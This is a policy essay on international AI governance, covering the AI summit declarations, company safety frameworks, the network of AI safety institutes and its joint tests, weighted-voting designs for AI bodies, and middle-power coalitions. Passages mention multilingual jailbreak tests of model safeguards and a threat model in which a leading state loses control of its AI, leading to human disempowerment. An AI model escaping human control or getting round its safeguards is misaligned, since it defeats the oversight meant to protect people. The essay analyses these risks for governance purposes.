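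A year later, Britain, China, Russia and the United States all endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit, the first held in the Global South. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 89 endorsers. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety". On security, it recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

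The change in wording probably helped bring the United States back. The Paris text endorsed the UN's plans for a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI, and mentioned gender equality and linguistic diversity. The New Delhi text leaves all of this out and refers twice to national laws or sovereignty. Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its earlier objections, since the New Delhi text has even less about global governance than the Paris text, which Britain had rejected as unclear.

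Sam Altman told the same summit that the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), but the declaration takes no steps towards creating one.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Companies made the firmest promises of the summit series. At Seoul, sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to assess its most advanced models and set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "intolerable". If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Each company also promised to publish a safety framework explaining this by the Paris summit.

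Twelve of the twenty companies have published a frontier AI safety policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the evaluator METR. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Inflection from the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

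One advantage of asking companies directly was that three Chinese companies signed the commitments even though the Chinese government had signed nothing in Seoul. But none of the three had published a framework by November 2025, and better-known Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed.

Many of the companies that published frameworks were slow to do so. More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so they appeared in the six weeks before the deadline or after it. A week after the Paris summit, the Midas Project, a watchdog, found that most of the original sixteen companies had failed to keep at least part of their promise (Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, 2025).

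Publishing a framework is also much easier than following one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them low scores. The commitments were often so vague that an outsider could not predict what a company would do or check afterwards whether it had kept them. If a company has not precisely defined an intolerable risk, it can always claim that its model does not pose one.

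Still, the frameworks have had an effect that the summits could not have had alone. Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly build reporting duties around the frameworks, and a legislature can set fines for companies that break their own published policies. The summit deserves only part of the credit, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had adopted such frameworks before Seoul. The summit pressed other companies to copy them.

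### Who belongs to the network of institutes

The leaders who signed the Seoul Declaration also agreed to link their countries' AI safety institutes, the government offices that test models and research their dangers. The network began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024) lists the four tasks they set themselves: research, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting test results, and help for countries with less expertise.

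Every member except Kenya had signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, so the founders recruited mostly from a group that did not include China. The launch statement sets no formal condition for joining, but Guey and colleagues class the network as "values-gated" and rate its membership the narrowest of the fifteen AI institutions and documents they compared.

China announced its own safety body around the time of the Paris summit, though CSIS notes that it works differently from the British and American institutes. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their capacity and resources for testing AI models. The Chinese effort and the British and American one could end up with different tests for the same dangers. Merging them would be awkward because a good test can reveal how to break a model's safeguards,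 and neither side would want to share that information with its rival.

The institutes have moved away from the word "safety". Britain's became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. That December, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

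Testing continued under the new names. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the next month President Trump signed an order on early access to models that put other agencies in charge, and Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether CAISI's tests would be part of the new scheme.

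### The joint tests

Members ran three joint tests in the network's first year. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, in November 2024, on Meta's freely downloadable model Llama 3.1. They tested its general knowledge, its command of several languages and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. This pilot was meant to find out how institutes in different countries could run the same test, and it did not cover catastrophic dangers.

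Singapore led the second test, in early 2025, to find out whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. Testers gave two downloadable models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered crime, privacy and copyright, and included attempts to trick the models into ignoring their rules. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. The quality of the automated grading, in which one AI model judges another's answers, also varied by language, and human reviewers had to check it.

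The third test, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cybersecurity. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents and drew few conclusions about the models. Their report lists every member of the network except the United States as a participant.

In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, which is for independent evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026) describes the document's advice on choosing tests, keeping records and drawing out a model's full abilities. Such advice matters because a model's score depends heavily on how the test is set up. If one institute gives a model ten attempts at a hacking task and another gives it one, they may disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

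The members could have done some of this work separately. Britain could have hired translators to test a downloadable model in Kiswahili, but Kenya's institute is better placed to judge whether an answer would help a criminal in Nairobi. Common methods are a clearer gain, since no country can make its results comparable with everyone else's by itself. But the network adds little on the most dangerous models. Governments get access to unreleased models through their own agreements with developers, and members promised to share what they learn only "as appropriate". The network cannot demand a model from a company or delay its release.

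### Large meetings and small groups

Guey and colleagues describe a choice between two kinds of institution. A group of like-minded states can agree on more but has fewer members, while an open institution attracts more states by accepting weaker content. On this view, a summit can include both the United States and China if it requires little of them, and a small technical group can do substantive work if it excludes one of them.

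The New Delhi summit fits this well, since its declaration had the most signatures and the least content of any in the series. The network of safety institutes also fits, though it has produced only three exercises and a guidance document in under two years.

Paris fits this pattern less well, because its statement asked for very little and the United States still declined to sign, objecting to the language. At Seoul, 27 countries from every inhabited continent, though not China, signed the series' most demanding text, so having many signatories did not prevent a specific promise. At Bletchley, the United States and China both signed the series' strongest warning about catastrophic harm. The later changes had at least as much to do with a new American administration and with hosts who wanted investment as with the number of countries taking part.

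How many countries attend a summit matters less than what the two great powers want at the time. No summit of any size has yet obtained a specific commitment from both.

### Evidence before rules

Defenders of the summits usually argue that governments have to agree on the facts before they can agree on limits. A government that believes advanced AI is harmless has no reason to restrict it, and many governments have no experts of their own to consult. After Bletchley, the British government told Parliament that a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio would help build a shared understanding of the dangers. An interim version appeared at the Seoul summit, and the first full International AI Safety Report, with more than a hundred contributors, came out a week before the Paris summit.

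The summits have also kept the rivals in contact. China refused to sign the Seoul texts but signed the Paris declaration, which the United States refused. The United States then signed in New Delhi. Because so little was at stake in each declaration, either power could decline one without leaving the series. A government that withdraws from a treaty usually finds it harder to return.

Critics reply that three years of summits have produced no binding rule. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for no more summits. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called Paris a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the summit's statement. The UN's scientific panel argued in July 2026 that waiting for better evidence is risky too, because by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

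The critics now have the stronger argument, though the defence was reasonable in 2023. If a lack of shared evidence had been the main obstacle, the declarations should have become more specific as the scientific reports accumulated, but they became vaguer. Contact is useful in a crisis, but the United States and China have since set up their own dialogue for that.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. President Guy Parmelin wants the Geneva summit to focus on international law and has urged smaller countries to organise so that a few major powers do not control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The Swiss could begin by asking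 for the proposals on risk thresholds that 27 governments planned to have ready before the Paris summit. China never joined that plan and the United States has since lost interest in it, but the request would at least show whether the other governments are still committed to it.

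## Votes weighted by population, wealth or investment

The AI summits take no votes, so no government can be outvoted. Two proposals for stronger bodies would let members outvote one another, but would give the great powers more votes than anyone else, instead of a formal veto, to make this acceptable to them. Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and technology entrepreneur, wants an assembly in which votes depend on population and GDP. Forethought, a research nonprofit, has described a jointly owned AI project in which votes depend on investment. The project is modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. No government appears to have taken up either plan.

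### An assembly to write the treaty

Guerreschi's precedent is the Philadelphia convention of 1787, which wrote the US constitution. A few states had laid the groundwork at a smaller meeting in Annapolis the year before. Under the Articles of Confederation, any one of the thirteen states could block an amendment, but the new constitution took effect once nine had ratified it. This approach is attractive for AI because a few governments could start the process and no single one could stop the rest.

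*Towards an Open Transnational Constitutional Convention for AI and Digital Communications* (2023) cites as encouraging Sam Altman's reported call that March for a global assembly on AI along the same lines. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* (2024) sets out a fuller plan. The first seven states and the first AI companies to join would draft the assembly's initial rules, enjoy temporary economic and political advantages, and then recruit others. *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, the campaign's roadmap, requires more than 50 states with at least half of the world's population and half of its GDP before the coalition fixes a date and settles the assembly's mandate. That mandate would be to create a powerful federal organization for AI in the spirit of the Baruch Plan.

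Votes would at first be weighted by population and GDP because states differ so much in power. A direct vote by the world's citizens is also impractical while some three billion people cannot read or lack internet access. Any state could join at any stage, including at later reviews of the treaty.

### Who could block a two-thirds vote

The published plan gives no exact formula or majority. The simplest version would count population and GDP equally:

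votes = (share of world population + share of world GDP) / 2

The table applies this formula to rounded UN population estimates and IMF GDP forecasts for 2026, and treats the EU as a single bloc. The United States, with 4 percent of population and 26 percent of GDP, gets the average of the two, or 15 percent of the votes.

| | Population, % | GDP, % | Votes, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 26 | 15 |
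| China | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| India | 18 | 4 | 11 |
| European Union | 5 | 18 | 11.5 |
| All others | 56 | 35 | 45.5 |

If decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, blocking one would take more than a third. No two of the four could do that, but any three could. Even the United States and China together would have only 32 percent, so they would need a partner such as Japan or Russia. If all the other countries voted together, their 68 percent would be enough to adopt a limit on AI training over the objections of the United States and China, which do most of it.

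A small bonus would prevent this. If the United States and China shared two and a half extra votes for every hundred, they would together have 34.5 out of 102.5, just over a third. If the bonus were large enough to let each block decisions alone, each would have more than a third of the votes. Together they would then have more than two-thirds, so they could pass anything they agreed on, even if everyone else objected.

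The choice of statistics matters nearly as much as the formula. The table converts GDP at market exchange rates. If the assembly adjusted for the lower prices in poorer countries, the American share of world GDP would drop to about 15 percent and China's would rise to about 20 percent. The United States would then have under 10 percent of the votes and China more than 18 percent.

India could object that it has fewer votes than the EU despite having more than three times as many people. But votes based on population alone would give China and India 35 percent together, enough to block any decision, and leave the United States with 4 percent. An older formula for the UN General Assembly averages each member's share of population, its share of contributions to the UN budget, and an equal share given to every member. WFM Canada's *Binding UNGA Decisions without Charter Amendment* (2017) argues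 that counting budget contributions should ease rich states' fear of being regularly outvoted by populous ones. The formula would still give the United States only about 9 percent of the vote.

The condition for opening the assembly also favours rich states. Countries other than the United States and China account for 57 percent of world GDP, or 39 percent if the EU is also excluded. If neither great power joined early, the assembly would need most of the EU to open.

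### From seven states to two men

According to the 2024 plan, its safety aims can't be met without the United States and China, but other states would join first for economic reasons. They would spend more than $15 billion on a joint public-private AI laboratory with an eventually independent supply chain. Members would gain advanced AI of their own and a stronger bargaining position with the great powers.

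The sum looks far too small. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) projects that the largest single training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue. An independent supply chain would also require Dutch, South Korean and Taiwanese companies to risk losing American customers. Even a successful laboratory would give its members a competitor to the American and Chinese developers but no means of restraining those developers.

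By January 2025 the campaign had become the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, Guerreschi (2025) still argued against leaving the treaty to the United States and China, because outsiders could not judge the progress of secret talks and states with no part in writing strict bans would refuse to obey them. The assembly would instead offer the two countries, and other powerful states, more decision-making power and a larger share of AI's benefits, but Guerreschi did not say how much more.

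About a year later, Guerreschi had concluded that "it is all in the hands of two men". Xi was unlikely to accept a treaty led by others, Trump surely would not, and even a perfect treaty among a hundred other nations would achieve nothing without them. The coalition therefore set out to persuade about a dozen people close to Trump, such as JD Vance and Steve Bannon, that he should lead a treaty with Xi. It wrote a strategy memo of more than 350 pages, including psychological profiles of the people it hoped to persuade.

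This is more realistic about power, but it does not answer the coalition's earlier objection that excluded states would refuse to comply. A treaty that Trump and Xi negotiated first would resemble MIRI's two-country council more than the Philadelphia convention, whatever assembly followed.

The campaign has not won state support. In 2024 it reported meetings with several interested governments, mostly African, and formal interest from a regional organization with more than 30 members. It aimed to recruit 15 to 30 states by November 2025. Its later appeals list ten campaign groups and more than 40 advisers but no government. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI had raised about $70,000 in total when it sought money in 2026 for private consultations in Washington.

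### How Intelsat shared out its votes

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose partners because it wanted a quick victory in the space race and a system that would carry American influence to developing countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that mostly served the rich Atlantic routes. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other nations. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements.

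Members put in capital and paid for the service, and their votes depended on how much they were expected to use it. Negotiators estimated use from international telephone traffic but also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share by including calls to places like Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The United States began with just over 60 percent of the votes. Countries that joined later could take no more than 17 percent between them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent.

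A partner with a permanent majority could have ignored everyone else, so fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 percent of the votes. In practice, the United States had to win over at least one European government. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not stop it. Most decisions, however, were unanimous.

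The Europeans had considered a rival system but lacked the technology. Membership in Intelsat gave them satellite service, a return on their money, free access to inventions and technical data, contracts for companies that could compete on price and quality, and a promise that members would renegotiate the terms. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, and it did. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the United States used the system, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself.

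By then the United States had secured the choice it cared about most, satellites that stay above one point on the Earth. These suited developing countries because they worked with cheaper ground stations. The network reached every continent in 1969. The United States gave up later influence in return for speed and control at the start. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001, after competition had cut its profits and the Cold War had ended.

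### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's 2026 design would use weighted votes to govern a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would own the most advanced models and hire companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI to build them. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and members would ban frontier training outside the project.

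The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which matter to the chip supply chain. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later, and leaves China out because the United States would refuse.

| Owner | Equity, % |
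|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| The other eight founders together | 15 |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10 |
| Later investors, including companies | 23 |

Votes are weighted by equity, though companies get no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Decisions about a model's basic goals, its deployment or the release of its weights (the files that contain the trained model) need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine.

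The United States would have an effective veto, since nothing could pass against its 52 percent of the votes. Its allies would depend almost entirely on the rule about founders for protection, under which any four of the other eight could block a major decision. The two-thirds vote might protect them very little. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and their shares did not count towards the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, which is enough to meet the threshold by itself.

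Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they stopped training frontier models. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the 10 percent. Half of that part would be divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9 percent, slightly below the 1 percent of investment that a country needs for a seat on the board. Countries that kept training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade.

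### Leaving with the model

Members of an AI project would have to worry that the largest member would copy the technology, which was not a concern in a satellite consortium. A government that seized a finished model could run it alone, and the American share of the votes would then be irrelevant.

As physical safeguards, Forethought proposes putting half of the project's data centres outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut all of them down. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding countries, six of which would have to agree before anyone could assemble a working model.

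Encryption and foreign kill switches would make it harder to steal the model quietly, but neither seems likely to stop a determined American government. Forethought proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible", and a model has to be decrypted somewhere before anyone can use it. Soldiers in a Texas data centre would control the machines that hold it, and could cut the lines to the kill switches before the allies knew what was happening. If the allies did destroy the model in time, most of the engineers who built it would still work for American companies and could build another. The allies would have half of the data centres and fewer of the people.

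The switches also have the same drawback as those MIRI left out of its draft treaty. If each founder could use them alone, one government could disable part of another's economy, and so could a hacker who broke into any founder's systems.

The allies' best protection might be the threat of a chip embargo, because the United States depends on allies far more for AI than it did for satellites, as Forethought notes. But an embargo would take years to work, and if a stolen model were as powerful as Forethought expects, it might help the United States replace its foreign suppliers. The promise to renegotiate would also be worth less than in 1964. The Europeans accepted weak terms then because they expected the American lead to shrink, whereas AGI might make the lead permanent. The draft delays the final terms until as late as five years after AGI exists, when the allies may have little left to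 bargain with.

### CERN for AI, MAGIC and wider shareholding

Other plans for joint AI projects differ mainly in whether they would allow competitors. A "CERN for AI" would be a shared laboratory like the European physics centre near Geneva, whose members pay according to national income but have one vote each. Most versions would operate alongside private companies. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. Equal votes would make either body fairer to small states than an Intelsat for AI, but less attractive to the United States.

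*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* instead proposes leaving development to one or more companies and encouraging people and governments worldwide to buy their shares. This needs no new treaty, so it could start sooner. But foreign shareholders would own part of a company subject to another country's laws, and their shares would not stop that country's government from taking control of the company in an emergency.

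### Which bodies would the public accept?

No published experiment appears to have asked people to choose between voting rules for an AI organization. The closest studies vary who belongs to such an organization and who leads it. Most are conjoint experiments, in which respondents choose between pairs of proposals with randomly assigned features, so researchers can measure how much each feature changes a proposal's chance of being chosen.

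For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in the summer of 2024. Respondents judged hypothetical AI agreements that had between 40 and 160 members and were written by different countries or organizations. Broad membership had the strongest appeal, and respondents preferred the UN as leader to the United States, China, the EU, or India and Brazil together. The paper shows these results in charts, without exact effect sizes. The results suggest that a project with nine founders and an American majority would start at a disadvantage with the public.

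Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Overall, putting safety before innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, while international rather than national authority raised it by only about 3. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international authority. In China and the United States, the two countries whose governments matter most, support was weaker. Chinese respondents preferred national authority, and Americans had no clear preference.

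In spring 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). "None of the above" was the most common single answer. More than half of those who chose an arrangement picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. Yet 72 percent of the whole sample rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. A formally multinational project with an American majority might satisfy both preferences, but the survey did not test one.

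The best evidence on public support for special rights for great powers concerns the UN itself. In 2019, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera tested nine features of a redesigned UN on 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. Their paper, *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, found that people's preferences depended partly on whether a reform would give their own country more influence or less. Their summary for Good Authority, *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, reports that Americans, Chinese and Russians tended to support their countries' vetoes, while people in the other three countries disliked the present arrangement. Both groups were willing to give vetoes to more large countries. The least popular idea everywhere was that decisions should bind only the states that accept them, which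 is how nearly all AI governance works today.

Giving a country a larger say in an organization can also improve the organization's standing with that country's public. Clark, Mikulaschek and Morse (2024), in *A Seat at the Table*, compared 15 countries that gained temporary seats on the Security Council with more than 100 that did not, and found that approval of the UN rose by about 4 percent in the countries with seats. Temporary members have no veto, so people seem to value influence even when others have more of it. Brutger and Clark (2021), in *At What Cost?*, argue that Americans weigh the cost of an international body against the influence it gives their country, and that conservatives respond more to influence. An AI organization modeled on Intelsat, which tied votes to investment, would give the United States more influence in return for more money.

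Public support for Guerreschi's assembly would be hardest to win in the United States. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries about different versions of a world government. Clear majorities across the sample favoured one described as democratic or as limited to global problems. The United States was the only country where no version won a majority. All these surveys describe hypothetical institutions, and support might fall once a real one had a budget and political opponents.

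### Wealth buys votes

When votes depend on money, poor countries have little influence and pay more for it relative to their income. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026), a study of more than 60 international organizations, found that one percent of the votes at the IMF costs the poorest fifth of countries about 26 times as much, relative to GDP, as it costs the richest fifth. High-income countries have about 70 percent of the votes. About two-thirds of IMF lending goes to countries aligned with the G7, though these countries have only 6 percent of the developing world's people. The study does not claim to prove that the votes cause this pattern, since aligned countries may differ in other ways. But an AI project with the same rules would decide who gets computing power and which models to release, and its majority owner would have similar reasons to favour its allies.

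Forethought's proposal to reserve a tenth of the equity for everyone else would spread some of the profits but little of the control. Rich states resist votes weighted by population because they would spread control more widely. In 1962 American officials decided not to negotiate Intelsat through the UN, partly because they expected developing countries to insist on one vote per country.

### Would a great power risk losing?

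Where the United States accepts weighted voting, it usually keeps enough votes to block decisions it dislikes. It has about 16.5 percent of the votes at the IMF, where the most important decisions need 85 percent. An 85 percent rule in Guerreschi's assembly would let China block decisions alone with its 17 percent, while the United States, with 15 percent, would have almost exactly the share needed to do the same. American negotiators would therefore want a slightly higher threshold or a slightly larger share, and either would restore the veto that the weighting was meant to replace.

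An organisation without weighted votes can also fail to bring in a great power. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) gives the example of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining without weighted votes and failed to bring in the United States. Senate objections to the wider law of the sea treaty also kept the country out, so voting rules only partly explain its absence.

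Large states sometimes accept voting rules under which they can lose. Germany can be outvoted in the EU's Council of Ministers, where many laws need the support of 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the population. It accepts this because it wins far more often than it loses and values the single market more than any one vote. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat in 1973, but only after nine years of control, and over a technology that could not threaten its survival. Germany is the more useful comparison for AI because it suggests starting with decisions that a great power could accept losing, such as the format of incident reports, before asking it to risk a vote on which AI systems it may train.

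## Coalitions of middle powers

Designers of governance frameworks give the great powers extra votes mainly to persuade the United States and China to join. Middle powers could instead begin without them. Countries such as Canada, Japan and the Netherlands have considerable economic power but cannot match American or Chinese AI on their own. A proposal from late 2025 would have middle powers use trade to stop anyone, including the great powers, from building superintelligence. In 2026 several governments began a milder effort to share computing power and safety testing so that they would not depend entirely on either great power.

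### Why a race would hurt middle powers

The 2025 proposal builds on *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier study by the same researchers. The study assumes that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest, so its lead can only grow. The race could then end in three ways. A country that sees it is losing may attack the leader's AI programme while it still can, starting a war between superpowers. If nobody attacks, the leader may lose control of its AI, which the researchers expect would end in human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of power. Or the leader may keep control and be able to overpower every other country.

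A middle power can neither win such a race nor stop it alone. It can ally with one side and hope for a good outcome, a strategy the researchers call the "Vassal's Wager". For Japan, the wager would succeed only if the United States built superintelligence first, kept control of it and avoided a war along the way. If each step had a 70 percent chance of going well, given the ones before it, the wager would succeed about a third of the time. Even then, Japan would have no recourse if the United States ignored its sovereignty.

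If AI stops improving before it can automate research, the future is harder to predict. The researchers still see dangers for middle powers, such as weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. Foreign companies might also automate large parts of middle powers' economies, leaving these countries with less diplomatic leverage.

This argument is weakest in assuming that the leader's advantage must grow. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that Chinese models close to the best are available at very low cost, so followers have kept up reasonably well so far. If that continues, middle powers have less to fear from a single winner and less reason to make sacrifices to stop the race.

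### How the pressure would build

Coalition members would accept limits and inspections like those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but without the US-China council that runs it. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them.

The agreement would set further penalties for countries outside it that pursued forbidden kinds of AI research. Each kind would have its own response, from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members would act at once to spread any retaliation among them. For the most dangerous research, they would recognise a right of self-defence, as if the country had launched an armed attack. This has the same legal problem as military action under MIRI's draft. The researchers also doubt that Britain or France could rely on nuclear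 threats, because the threshold for carrying them out would be unclear and they allow no small first step.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. The population condition is harder to meet. On rounded IMF and UN figures, Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the UK together have about 30 percent of world GDP but only 9 percent of the population. The EU and India alone would meet both conditions, with about 22 percent of GDP and 23 percent of the population. Without India, the rich countries would need to add a group such as Bangladesh, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria.

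India may be difficult to recruit. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) examines how India, Singapore and South Korea gain influence by delaying commitments, siding with a great power on selected issues and mediating between rival sets of rules. A binding agreement directed at both great powers would leave these countries much less room to do this.

As more countries joined, staying out would cost more, because a non-member would lose more of its customers and suppliers. A great power could join by accepting the same limits and inspections as everyone else. If China joined after most of Asia and Europe had, the United States would face an embargo by nearly all its trading partners, and the researchers expect it would give in.

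But China would have to halt its own AI research first, while the United States was still racing. If the embargo then failed to stop the Americans, China would have lost the race by its own choice. China would probably wait until the coalition had shown that it could seriously hurt the United States, which would be much harder without China.

### What members could withhold

The replacement times in this table are rough judgements, since no great power has yet had to replace all of these supplies at once.

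| Supply | Who controls it | How soon a great power could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML in the Netherlands, with German optics and some American parts | Many years |
| Manufacture of advanced AI chips | TSMC in Taiwan | Several years, though TSMC already has a factory in Arizona |
| Memory for AI chips | Two South Korean companies and one American | Several years for China; partly at once for the United States |
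| Wafers, chemicals and purified silicon | Mainly Japan, Germany and South Korea | One to a few years, with stockpiles to fill the gap |
| Customers for AI | Governments and companies in every member country | Hard to replace, but investors could cover losses for a time |
| Researchers | The researchers themselves | At once, if they choose to emigrate |

Members have already used much of this leverage against China, which cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines or, legally, most of the best AI chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, but it had not yet made a working chip. Members still have leverage over some less obvious supplies. Liu (2026) notes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, a Cambridge analysis, that Germany and South Korea purified about 69 percent of the silicon for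 China, the largest producer of the raw material.

The United States depends more on these supplies, but it also has leverage over the suppliers. Brookings notes that US export rules apply to some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from serving American customers, the United States could cut off the American parts ASML needs to serve anyone.

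Liu also gives an example of such pressure backfiring. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. The case only partly tests how fast a country can adapt, because Japan kept granting licences and South Korean factories kept running.

The researchers expect that the great powers could build their own supply chains in a few years, so if the coalition cuts off supplies early, they would have time to replace them. If the coalition waits until superintelligence is close, a great power may accept any economic loss for a chance at total victory, and it would already own enough chips to keep going. The researchers concede that economic isolation might then fail, which is why their proposal also includes self-defence.

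### Canada, South Korea and the Netherlands

Canada would risk a lot by joining. It sends roughly 70 percent of its goods exports to the United States. Those sales are worth about a sixth of its GDP, so if American retaliation cut them by a tenth, Canada could lose nearly 2 percent of GDP. The two countries also run their air defence jointly, and about 80 percent of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States (McLauchlan 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). Canada controls little that American AI companies could not buy elsewhere, so its main contribution would be diplomatic.

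South Korea would matter far more to the coalition and would risk even more. Semiconductors made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025, and the United States and China each bought nearly a fifth of its total exports. An embargo on both would therefore damage its largest industry in its two largest markets. South Korea also faces a nuclear-armed neighbour and hosts about 28,500 American troops, so to join, its president would have to consider superintelligence a more urgent threat than North Korea.

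The Netherlands is the easiest of the three to imagine as a member, at least if the rest of the EU joined too. It sells most of its exports inside the EU. The EU sets one trade policy for all its members, and a 2023 law lets it retaliate when a country outside the bloc puts economic pressure on one of them. ASML would bear much of the cost, since it has recently made around a third of its machine sales in China. The Dutch also depend on the United States for defence through NATO.

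### Pressing members one at a time

The United States could press members to leave one at a time, without confronting the coalition as a whole. It could offer Canada lower tariffs and Dutch companies exemptions from export controls if their countries left, and remind South Korea of the American troops stationed there. Each departure would weaken the remaining members' position and make the next member easier to persuade. China could do the same with access to its market and its rare earths.

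When a critic raised this objection, one of the researchers conceded that the first version of the proposal did not address it. The researcher suggested very heavy penalties for members that left, but relied more on members' conviction, arguing that a government would be hard to bribe if it believed that even the best outcome of superintelligence was an American AI power dismantling its state.

Heavy penalties for leaving would also discourage countries from joining. It would be better for members to stay because they are convinced of the danger, but every country with an important supply would have to be convinced, and a change of government in The Hague or Seoul could undo this. No government appears to have adopted the proposal, and none has publicly described the danger in similar terms.

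Forethought has a similar fear but recommends nearly the opposite. It expects that American companies will probably develop superintelligence and that the United States could end up producing, for example, 99 percent of world GDP. It thinks middle powers should use America's need for their help to beat China as leverage. This would take less courage from South Korea than an embargo, but it is still a version of the Vassal's Wager in which middle powers bargain for something in return for their support.

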